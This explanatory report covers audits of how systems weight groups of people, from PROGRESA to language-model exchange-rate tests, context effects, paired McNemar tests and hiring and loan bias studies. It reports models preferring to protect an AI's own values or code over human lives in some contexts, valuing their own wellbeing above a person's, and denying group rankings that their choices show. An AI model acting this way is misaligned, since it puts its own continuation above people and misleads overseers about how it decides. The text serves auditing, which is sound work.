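An earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion about indigenous households. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, estimated that PROGRESA gave them a higher weight, enough to move a household up by about 13 percentiles. The estimate was uncertain enough that the true extra weight could have been zero. The draft used a wider sample that included households without young children, and its formula added the effects of different traits instead of multiplying them. It also measured consumption in pesos, while the main results in the published version use the logarithm of consumption.

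Logarithms measure proportional gains. Suppose one household spends 100 pesos a month per person and gains 15, while another spends 200 and gains 20. The second gains more pesos, but its gain is only 10%, compared with 15% for the first. If researchers measure gains in pesos and the system ranks the first household higher, it seems to favour a household that gains less. If they use logarithms, the first household gains more, so the same ranking can be explained without favouritism.

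Choosing logarithms therefore builds in a judgement that an extra peso matters more to somebody who has less. Most people would probably agree, and Björkegren and colleagues cite research on self-reported wellbeing in Mexico that fits this judgement. But using logarithms moves some of the concern for the poor out of the group weight and into the measured benefit. The weight on indigenous households became positive again when the researchers switched consumption back to pesos as a check, and also when they used only whether each household was eligible, without its exact rank. In both checks it remained much smaller, compared with the weights on other traits, than the ranking alone would suggest. The published analysis therefore gives good evidence that indigenous households ranked highly mainly because they gained more, but it does not settle whether their weight was slightly below or slightly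 above that of other households.

Leaving out an outcome can cause larger errors. The method treats any unmeasured outcome as if the scheme either had no effect on it or placed no value on it. When Björkegren and colleagues removed consumption from the model, their estimates went back to roughly what the raw ranking suggested. An auditor with data only on sick days and school attendance would have concluded that PROGRESA strongly favoured indigenous households.

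A large value for *a* can be a sign that the model leaves something out. In the 2021 draft, *a* accounted for 98% of the welfare gain for the median household. The draft suggests that officials may simply have valued giving people money, or that they were responding to factors outside the model, such as food security or politics.

When traits are correlated, the fit can assign a weight to the wrong group. Suppose officials are biased against an ethnic group that also tends to be poor. If the analyst leaves ethnicity out of the weights, the fit may attribute the officials' decisions to a preference about income. Including both traits helps, but if nearly everyone in the group is poor, the analyst may be unable to separate the two effects. Björkegren and colleagues recommend including the traits that people think should count along with those that raise concerns about bias. The analyst must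 still decide which possible biases to check for.

Correlation can also make officials' preference for helping certain people look like a preference for a certain outcome. Suppose officials want to help the neediest families, and those families happen to spend more of any grant on food. If the model lacks a good measure of need, its estimates may suggest that officials weighted all families equally and valued food consumption. This is plausible for PROGRESA, because officials designed its score to find poor families rather than those who would gain the most. The apparent disagreement between officials and families over consumption could partly reflect differences in need that the five traits don't measure.

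Even a perfect estimate of the implied weight would not reveal what anybody intended. Officials drew up the original PROGRESA score before the experiment had measured its effects, so they could have valued all families equally and guessed wrongly about who would gain most. A hospital could likewise value all patients equally but underestimate how much a treatment helps older ones. Gains to one group can count for less because of a wrong guess like these or because the decision-maker values that group less. Better evidence may be enough to correct a wrong guess, but it gives someone who values the group less no reason to decide differently.

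### What data the method needs

The hardest requirement is evidence on how much different people gain. Ideally, this comes from an experiment that includes both people the system would select and people it would turn down. If a hospital offers a care programme only to patients who score above a cutoff, it cannot tell from its records how much patients below the cutoff would have gained. The hospital could find out by first offering places at random to patients with a wide range of scores.

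PROGRESA's experiment only partly met this requirement. The published analysis estimated gains from 6,784 potentially eligible households but ranked 7,767. About 14% of the ranked households were ineligible, so the researchers had to predict their gains from those of eligible households with similar traits. Ranking only eligible households gave broadly similar results. Researchers can also estimate gains without an experiment, but they must then assume that recipients were otherwise comparable with non-recipients.

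The experiment also has to be large, because it must measure how gains differ between groups as well as the average gain. Even the data from PROGRESA, one of the most closely studied social programmes in the world, left the weights on health and schooling very uncertain. A clinic with 50 places a month would struggle to get more precise estimates on its own.

Rankings are easier to collect. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, adding ranked households made the weights considerably more precise once the sample for estimating gains was large enough. Researchers who can run the software can easily have it rank thousands of extra cases. Outsiders don't need the system's code or its full inputs if they have the final ranking and the relevant traits. They can also use a list of who was accepted and who was refused, although the estimates will usually be less precise.

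*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical support for the idea that values can be recovered from imperfect decisions. It studies power means, a family of formulas that range from counting only the worst-off person, through a simple average, to giving more weight to those who benefit most. If researchers know how much each person benefits under every option, they can learn which formula a policy maker is using from a manageable number of past judgements, even if some contain errors. That condition is hard to meet, because most institutions have not measured these benefits.

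Differences in cost can also distort the results. If treating a villager costs the clinic twice as much as treating a townsperson, each villager takes the place of two townspeople, so a low ranking for villagers may reflect the expense. PROGRESA avoided this problem because 99.2% of the households in the sample received between 725 and 750 pesos. But families who received money shared some of it with their neighbours, which may have distorted the results. If indigenous families shared more or less than others, the estimated weights would be wrong, and the experiment could measure only the average amount of sharing.

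Hiring and lending need a different version of the model. An employer usually wants the applicants who will perform best, not those whose lives the job would improve most. Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing each person's gain with the predicted outcome if that person is selected. A low weight on disabled applicants would then mean that the employer was passing them over for people it could expect to perform worse. That would be evidence of bias, but to measure how much the rejected applicants lost, an auditor would still need to know what the job would have been worth to them.

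## Measuring how a language model values different people

The hardest evidence to get for PROGRESA was how much each household gained. Researchers who study a language model can specify the gain in the question. They might ask the model to choose between saving ten lives in one country and eight in another. A saved life is the same sort of gain in both places, so choosing the eight suggests that the model gives more weight to people in the second country.

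In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a systematic test from questions of this kind. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Later studies have confirmed that models rank groups of people fairly consistently, though the size of the gaps between groups depends much more than the ranking does on the wording and setting of the question.

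### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions, which make a model pick one of two outcomes. Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only the letter A or B as an answer. They used 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. To avoid asking about all 124,750 possible pairs, their program concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value and had rarely come up so far.

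Some models pick the same letter whichever option it labels. For example, GPT-4o picked A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and picked A again when the two were swapped. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated A as indifference, which is plausible here because $3,000 lies between the other two sums. To cancel out this tendency, they asked each question ten times in each order, so that always picking the same letter counts as a 50–50 split.

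The next step gives each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome over others. The chance of picking outcome x over outcome y is modelled as

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. The researchers chose the values of μ and σ that best reproduced the model's choices, leaving out some pairs to test the fit. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to coin flips.

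To compare groups, the researchers asked about different numbers of people in each group and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

In the utility formula a ln(N) + b, N is the number of people helped, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 every time N doubles. The number a sets how quickly utility rises with N. Because ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of helping one person. An exchange rate is the number of units of one outcome that a model treats as equal to one unit of another. Researchers calculate it by finding the quantities at which the two outcomes' curves reach the same utility.

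Suppose the heart clinic is considering a language model to help with referrals. A researcher asks it about preventing heart attacks and finds that a is 1 for both groups, while b is 1.00 for townspeople and 0.31 for villagers. Preventing one heart attack in town has a utility of 1.00. Preventing N in the villages has a utility of ln(N) + 0.31, which equals 1.00 when ln(N) = 0.69, so N is 2. The exchange rate is two villagers to one townsperson, and a villager's implied weight is half a townsperson's.

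### What the choices implied

In its choices, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Its choices also implied that one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives, and that its own wellbeing counted for more than a middle-class American's. When researchers ask directly, models deny ranking one group's lives above another's, so an auditor cannot rely on a model's own description of how it values different groups.

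Models newer than GPT-4o also produce consistent rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 93% of held-out choices between the lives of people in different countries and almost 99% of those between the lives of people of different religions.

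The Center for AI Safety, the research group behind *Utility Engineering*, also runs a public website, the *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks countries using the choices of GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model chooses which country's growing influence it would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. Somebody can distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's, so these rankings can't replace exchange rates between lives.

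### Why small shifts produce large exchange rates

When both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a), where b₁ belongs to the group with the higher curve. Each equal increase in the gap b₁ − b₂ therefore multiplies the rate by the same factor. With a = 1, the rate doubles each time the gap grows by 0.69. The table shows what this would mean at the clinic if the townspeople's b stayed at 1.00 and every σ were 1.

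| Villagers' b | Villagers treated as equal to one townsperson | Times out of 20 the model would pick one townsperson over one villager |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 14 |
| −0.38 | 4 | 17 |
| −1.30 | 10 | 19 |

A change from 17 picks to 19 raises the rate from four to ten. The fit pools many comparisons, so chance errors largely average out. But if a new wording pushes every answer about villagers in the same direction, asking more questions with that wording won't average out the distortion.

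Flatter curves make the problem worse. If the slope a were 0.5, a shift of 0.69 would quadruple the rate. If the two groups have different slopes, no single rate exists, because the rate changes with the number of people. For example, with b at 0 for both groups and slopes of 1 for townspeople and 0.8 for villagers, one villager equals one townsperson, but 100 villagers equal only about 40 townspeople.

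Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed the questions inside unrelated software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This is good evidence for the broad ranking but weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because most of a correlation across hundreds of outcomes comes from big differences, such as the one between an asteroid impact and a free kayak. One country's curve could move by 0.69, doubling its exchange rate, and hardly affect the correlation.

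### The same questions in five writing contexts

None of those checks changed the task the model was doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models answer while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers with those from a neutral version that set no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing, but a rerun with one-letter answers only gave similar patterns.

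One of their two experiments adapted the *Utility Engineering* test to 50 outcomes. These included averting a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions, along with sums of money, animals saved, world events and gains for AI systems. The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. In every context, saving a life tended to rank above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. But 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two contexts.

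The exchange rates varied more across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Highest rate divided by lowest, median pair | Agreement on the order of human-life outcomes in the two least similar contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 | 0.59 |
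| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the least stable exchange rates overall but kept the human-life outcomes in nearly the same order. Their positions changed mostly relative to other outcomes, such as money or the fate of AI systems. For six of the seven regions, the model ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death there when the context was a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts, so an auditor who used only the neutral question would have missed this.

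The figure of 2.47 cannot serve as a margin of error for the ten-to-one rate, because the two studies calculated rates differently. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, measured from a zero point of "no change", whereas Mazeika and colleagues looked for the number of lives at which two curves meet. The 2.47 figure also covers all kinds of pairs, including money against animals, and it compares the two most extreme of five contexts. Some of that gap is sampling noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context makes no difference. Rates differed by a factor of about 1.55 between two typical contexts.

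But noise is unlikely to explain most of it. In their other experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the better "vibes" and which is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context altered the country rankings significantly in 37% of the comparisons they tested. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%.

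The same experiment suggests that a bare question does not reveal a model's default view. All five models were more favourable to richer countries in the neutral version than on average across contexts, and more favourable to poorer ones in the video script. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini, which used bare questions, concluded that the model systematically favoured the richer countries of the Global North. On matters of taste, such as culture or beauty, the models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South.

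These results show that a model's exchange rate between two groups can depend on where people use the model. They do not show that the weights average out to equality, or that the ten-to-one rate was a fluke, since GPT-4o was not among the five models. A drop by a factor of 2.47 would reverse a rate of 1.5 to one but would still leave a ten-to-one rate at about four to one.

### When "equal" is an allowed answer

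A forced choice leaves out "no preference", the answer most people would hope for. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o the country comparisons on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a middle, a ranking of countries reappeared. They conclude that such rankings are largely a product of the test and that it is a mistake to call them deep-seated biases.

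A model with no preference should split its answers evenly or always pick the same letter, and asking each question with the options in both orders turns either pattern into a tie. GPT-4o showed neither pattern, so something in the model breaks ties between countries in a consistent direction, even if it would call them ties when given that option. The neutral answer may also be a trained response, like the denials models give when asked directly about such preferences.

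Which version of the test matters more depends on what the system does. A chatbot that discusses health policy can answer that all lives count equally, in which case its hidden ranking may never affect anyone. Software that orders 400 referrals for 50 places has to rank one patient 50th and another 51st. If it consistently ranks villagers lower in close cases, they lose places. A clinic could avoid this by drawing lots among equally ranked patients, provided the software was allowed to report ties.

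Khan and colleagues also tested five models on opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. When they had models compare job-application letters, asking for reasons before the rating considerably changed some results. An exchange rate based on one-letter answers may therefore be a poor guide to a system that reasons before it recommends.

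### Whether the rankings are values

Mazeika and colleagues believe that language models have coherent value systems, which become more consistent as the models become more capable. Part of their evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman looked for a stronger sign of values by testing whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant summary, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if it won. The outcome might be saving lives in a country that the model's own choices had ranked near the top or bottom. Other language models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached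 to each.

Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the difference could easily be chance. The test could detect better work, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers added a plea to try hard. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So the models responded to the stakes in some cases, but not to their own rankings of people and policies.

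This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a model secretly pursues the interests of one nationality, but much less so for decision support, where the recommendation is a choice between people and a ranking can do harm without any extra effort from the model. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, although the effects on their task performance were mixed or absent.

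*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes a middle position. It forced models to choose between competing values, then tried to shift their priorities. Context and deliberate steering changed the priorities easily, but only within limits, which the paper calls "bounded plasticity". The experiments used a single theory of values and a language model to score the answers. Still, the pattern fits the results of Trhlik and colleagues well, where context reordered neighbouring outcomes but left the broad order intact. For practical purposes, a measured weight describes a model's behaviour in a particular task.

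### What an hour is worth in 193 countries

Most of these tests involve dramatic decisions that few systems will ever make. He, Goethals and colleagues tested an everyday one in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026). They asked five models whether a user should accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, and changed only the user's country. Offers rose from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents. The table gives the average offer, in dollars, at which each model began advising the user to accept.

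| Model | Europe | North America | Oceania | Asia | South America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

Every model set the highest price for Europeans' time, and all but Mistral Large 3 set the lowest for Africans'. GLM-5.2's minimum price was $1.10 for an African user and $6.30 for a European. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers recorded anything below $1 as $1.

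These amounts are not group weights, because a dollar usually does more for a poorer person, as in the analysis of PROGRESA. A model that cared equally about everyone could still accept less money for users in poorer countries. Average income alone accounts for more than 80% of the variation between countries in the answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which suggests that those two models were roughly estimating local wages. Average income explains much less of the variation for the other three. The models also tended to set lower prices in Asia and South America than national output per person would predict. He and colleagues take no position on which pattern would be fair, but a user loses money if an assistant bargaining for them gives in early.

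The answers depended on wording here too. Under one of three phrasings, Mistral Large 3's price was $25 for all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was $25 for most of them. In the earlier results, GPT-4o's choices placed a Pakistani life above an American one, whereas these models' prices were highest for a European's hour. The results do not contradict each other, because the models and questions differ, but they don't support a general claim that language models favour rich countries or poor ones.

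### Running and reporting a test

An auditor should start by comparing the people the system will affect, even if other comparisons have made headlines. For the heart clinic, those are villagers and townspeople, and probably also patients of different ages, sexes and races. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, and that someone try to overturn the findings. Registering the groups and wordings in advance makes it harder to publish only the gaps that suit one side.

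The auditor should include the system's real instructions and typical documents with the questions, and have the model reason before answering if it does so in use. If the clinic will use the model both to rank referrals and to draft letters, the auditor should test both tasks. Each option should also state what happens to everyone, because a model asked which state of the world it prefers may compare two pieces of good news without assuming that the people in the other option will die.

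An auditor should ask every question with the options in both orders. The Center for AI Safety's website records a tie when the preferred option changes with the order, and it leaves refusals out of its scores. The auditor should report how often the model does each, since a model that refuses mainly when one group is involved is treating that group differently. The auditor should also run the test with and without an "equal" option, to show how often the model chooses "equal" and whom it favours when it can't.

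The results should come as a range. Here is what the clinic's auditor might report, with invented numbers.

| Task | Villagers treated as equal to one townsperson (95% interval) | Chose "equal" when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking referrals | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) | 61% |
| Drafting letters to family doctors | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 94% |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | 98% |

An average of 1.3 would hide the most important result, which is that villagers do worst in the one task that decides who gets a place. The report should give the range of 0.9 to 1.8 and name the task that produced each end. It should also state which version of the model the auditor tested and how many people the questions involved, because the rate can change with that number.

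To judge whether the smaller gaps are meaningful, the auditor could ask the same questions about two groups the model should value equally, such as patients with odd and even record numbers. If the model treated 1.3 odd-numbered patients as equal to one even-numbered patient, the ratio of 1.2 for drafting letters would mean very little, but the 1.8 for ranking referrals would still need explaining.

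## Testing decisions by changing one detail about a person

A lender's software reads one application at a time and recommends approval or refusal, so it never has to choose between one townsperson and two villagers. A preference that shows up in such forced choices may or may not affect its recommendations. An auditor can find out with a paired test, which means submitting the same case twice with one detail about the person changed, and comparing the decisions. Economists have long tested employers by sending out matching applications under different names. Software is easier to test because an auditor can submit the same case thousands of times, while an employer would notice the repeated résumés.

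### Counting the flips

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor writes two versions of each of 2,500 loan files. The applicant belongs to a minority religion in one version and to the majority religion in the other.

| | Majority version approved | Majority version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,300 | 224 |
| Minority version refused | 131 | 845 |

The model approves 1,524 of the minority versions and 1,431 of the majority versions, a gap of 3.7 percentage points. In 2,145 files the decision is the same both times, so these files give no evidence about which religion the model favours. The other 355 files flip. If religion made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the split would be close to 178 and 177. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the real split is from an even one. With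 b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the value is 93² / 355, or about 24. If religion had no effect, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and one above 24 less than one time in a million.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had compared 2,500 minority applicants with 2,500 different majority applicants and found the same approval rates as in the paired test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 130 tries. Differences in income and credit history would have made the comparison less precise.

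The total number of flips is a poor measure of bias, because language models often give different answers to identical text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If changing an applicant's religion alters 14% of decisions, most of those flips could therefore be noise. Random flips go in both directions about equally, so they don't create a false gap in McNemar's test, but they make a real one harder to detect. An auditor should also run each file twice without changing anything and report how often the decision flips.

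A model can also favor one group in nearly all the decisions that change when a detail is swapped, but favor that group only slightly overall. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas in which two people propose different decisions, then swapped which of the two was the woman. They set the models' randomness to zero, and the swap changed 8.1% of decisions on average. In 98.5% of the cases where Qwen3-14B's decision changed, the model sided with the woman both before and after the swap. Across all the dilemmas, however, it sided with the woman only 54.6% of the time.

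### From flips to a weight

An auditor can turn an approval gap into a group weight by changing a second detail until the gap disappears. Suppose a language model helps the heart clinic with referrals, and it recommends a place for half of the townspeople whose files state a 10% risk of heart attack. Villagers reach the same rate only at a stated risk of 14%. These two risks work like decision thresholds, so a missed case counts as much as 9 false alarms in town and about 6.1 in the villages. If a false alarm is equally bad in both places, a villager's implied weight is about 0.68 times a townsperson's.

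### Job applicants in 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used a variant of the paired test that also shows how much a trait counts compared with qualifications. They generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and based the candidates' education, skills and experience on public labour statistics. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and with or without a reported disability. A short block near the top of each version stated all three traits.

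A model read the job requirements and two résumés, then picked one candidate. The résumés always came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications as well as demographics. Each of the 29 models made 70,800 choices, enough for a regression to separate the effect of each trait from the effects of qualifications and résumé order. The regression multiplies each difference between the two candidates by a coefficient and adds the results to predict the logarithm of the odds that the model picks the first candidate. The coefficient for being female was 0.119, and e to the power 0.119 is about 1.13, so being female raised a candidate's odds of being picked by about 13%.

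Twenty of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. These models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates, but on average the models clearly put them at a disadvantage. Given two equally qualified candidates, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over one without a disability about 48 times in 100.

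These effects look larger when compared with education than with work experience. Wang and colleagues equate the advantage for women with about one extra year of education and the advantage for Black candidates with eight months. By the same coefficients, the disability penalty equals six to seven months of education. But the models gave a year of work experience more than four times the weight of a year of education, so the advantage for women equals less than three months of experience and the disability penalty about six weeks.

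The human figures below come from a 2023 review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers and counted the positive replies. The model figures are averages of the models' separate results, so the advantage for Black candidates is 9% here, not 8%.

| Comparison | Human employers | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4% more for women | 13% more for women |
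| Black and White candidates | 32% fewer for Black candidates | 9% more for Black candidates |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer for disabled candidates | 6% fewer for disabled candidates |

The evidence that employers and the models lean in opposite directions on race is convincing, but the exact ratios are less so. Another large experiment, with Fortune 500 companies, found a penalty of only about 9% for Black applicants, and one on disability found a penalty of 26%. Employers in these experiments could also reply to as many applicants as they liked, whereas the models had to choose one of two.

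The models' preferences also varied by occupation. The advantage for women was greater in better-paid jobs, and the disability penalty was greatest in occupations with the most disabled workers. Human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, so an applicant can hope to do better elsewhere, but models from every vendor showed the same pattern.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into one that follows instructions. To measure its effect, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with the same models before post-training. The last two columns below show each trait's coefficient divided by the coefficient for a year of education.

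| Candidate | Selected, before | Selected, after | Years of education, before | Years of education, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3% more | 13% more | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | 2% more | 10% more | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | 3% less | 8% less | −1.6 | −0.9 |

On the regression's logarithmic scale, post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates by 396% and 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographics. But the models chose almost at random before post-training, and it also increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty grew by a smaller percentage than any of these weights, so the years of education needed to offset it fell by almost half.

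The percentages still matter most to applicants, because they determine who gets the job. But the comparison with education suggests that post-training mainly made the models respond more strongly to everything in the résumé, and did much less to change how they weigh gender or race against qualifications.

Post-training also changed how the models dealt with missing information. When a résumé had no work history, the models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other candidates with the same gap, and they penalised disabled candidates the most. Human employers do something similar when they fill gaps in an application with assumptions about a group. Wang and colleagues do not settle whether the models' assumptions are accurate.

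To find out why disabled candidates did worst, the researchers examined Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose developer has published all its training data. They used language models to classify 110,295 safety examples from its post-training. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The difference was greater among examples about how people perceive or treat the group, where disability had 33% fewer than race and 22% fewer than gender. Among examples that argued for the group's equal standing, disability had 40% fewer than race and 34% fewer than gender.

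Measurements inside the larger Olmo-3 model fit this explanation. By the final layer, post-training had shifted the effect of the labels "female" and "Black" towards selection and the effect of "disabled" slightly away from it. The training data may well be the cause, but the study did not include retraining a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

### Looking for traits nobody listed

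Wang and colleagues chose their three traits in advance, and legally required hiring audits, such as New York City's, also focus on protected groups. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that draws up its own list of factors to test. It searches for unmentioned factors, which are details that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. The search has five steps.

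1. The program sorts the case files into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three files from each. A language model reads these 30 files and suggests traits that might sway a biased reviewer, without seeing any decisions by the model under test. For each trait, it also writes one instruction for adding the trait to a file and another for removing it.
2. A second language model follows these instructions to write two versions of each file. A third checks the edits and rejects traits whose edits also changed something else. This check eliminated 42% of the candidate traits.
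3. The model under test decides the original cases and explains its reasoning. If it cites a trait as a reason in more than 30% of them, the program drops that trait.
4. The model then decides both versions of about 200 files, and the program applies McNemar's test. It keeps doubling the sample for the traits that still look promising and drops those with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.
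5. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever a decision flipped. A trait stays on the list only if the tested model cited it in 30% of these cases or fewer.

When a program tests many traits, some will appear to matter by chance. Among 100 traits with no effect, about five would pass at the usual 5% level. The program uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of traits. It typically tested 30 to 190 traits per model, so each had to pass at a level between about 0.16% and 0.03%. At the stricter end, McNemar's statistic has to exceed about 13 instead of 3.84. Checking the results again at every stage also raises the chance of a false positive, so the program sets very strict thresholds early on and relaxes them as the sample grows.

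The check on the reasoning agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and most of its mistakes were finding a citation that the humans did not. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the whole program by instructing a model to favour certain loan applicants and hide that it was doing so. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases and identified their direction correctly each time. In five runs on one model, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence of no bias.

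### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 in three roles: screening job applicants, assessing loan applications and deciding university admissions. The table lists the unmentioned factors and shows how many percentage points higher the approval rate was for the people named. Where several versions of the same trait passed, it gives the largest gap.

| Model | Hiring (1,336 résumés) | Loans (2,500 applications) | Admissions (1,500 applications) |
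|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black names 3.3 | Women 2.1, fluent English 3.5, formal writing 3.3 | Minority applicants 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Fluent English 4.8, formal writing 4.4 | Minority applicants 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.8, fluent English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 3.0, Black names 3.4 | Women 1.7 | Women 2.7, minority applicants 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black names 3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
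| QwQ-32B | Women 3.7, Black applicants 5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minority names 2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 5.1, Black names 3.7 | Minority ethnicity 6.0, minority religion 3.7 | Minority applicants 4.6 |

All the gender gaps favour women and all the racial gaps favour minorities, as in the study of 177 occupations. Claude Sonnet 4's religion gap is the same size as the one in the invented loan example. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped.

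QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers for a job whose description did not mention languages. A follow-up suggested that the model was responding to ethnicity or culture as well as language skills in general. A factor can be as arbitrary as how formally someone writes. Gemma 3 27B assessed a request for a holiday loan from an applicant with an income of $197,930 and a good credit score. When the applicant wrote casually about being "pretty good about handling my money", the model called the holiday a significant red flag and refused the loan. It approved the same loan when the wording was formal. Penalties for informal or incorrect English probably fall mostly on people with less schooling and people writing in a second language.

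In another example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Its response raised possible fraud when the file described the applicant as Caucasian, but called the income strong when the file described the applicant as African American. Pairs like this show how a model can justify opposite decisions with the same facts. A single pair proves little because the model answered each version only once, with randomness turned on, so the evidence for bias comes from the count over all the files.

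"None" in the table does not mean that a model ignored these traits. The program drops traits that a model cites, and Grok 4.1 Fast's responses often discussed applicants' race openly. The program sometimes dropped a trait even when Grok's response mentioned it only to call it irrelevant.

About a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero, even though the same traits had statistically significant effects under McNemar's test. The researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals wider than necessary.

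### Small and overlapping groups

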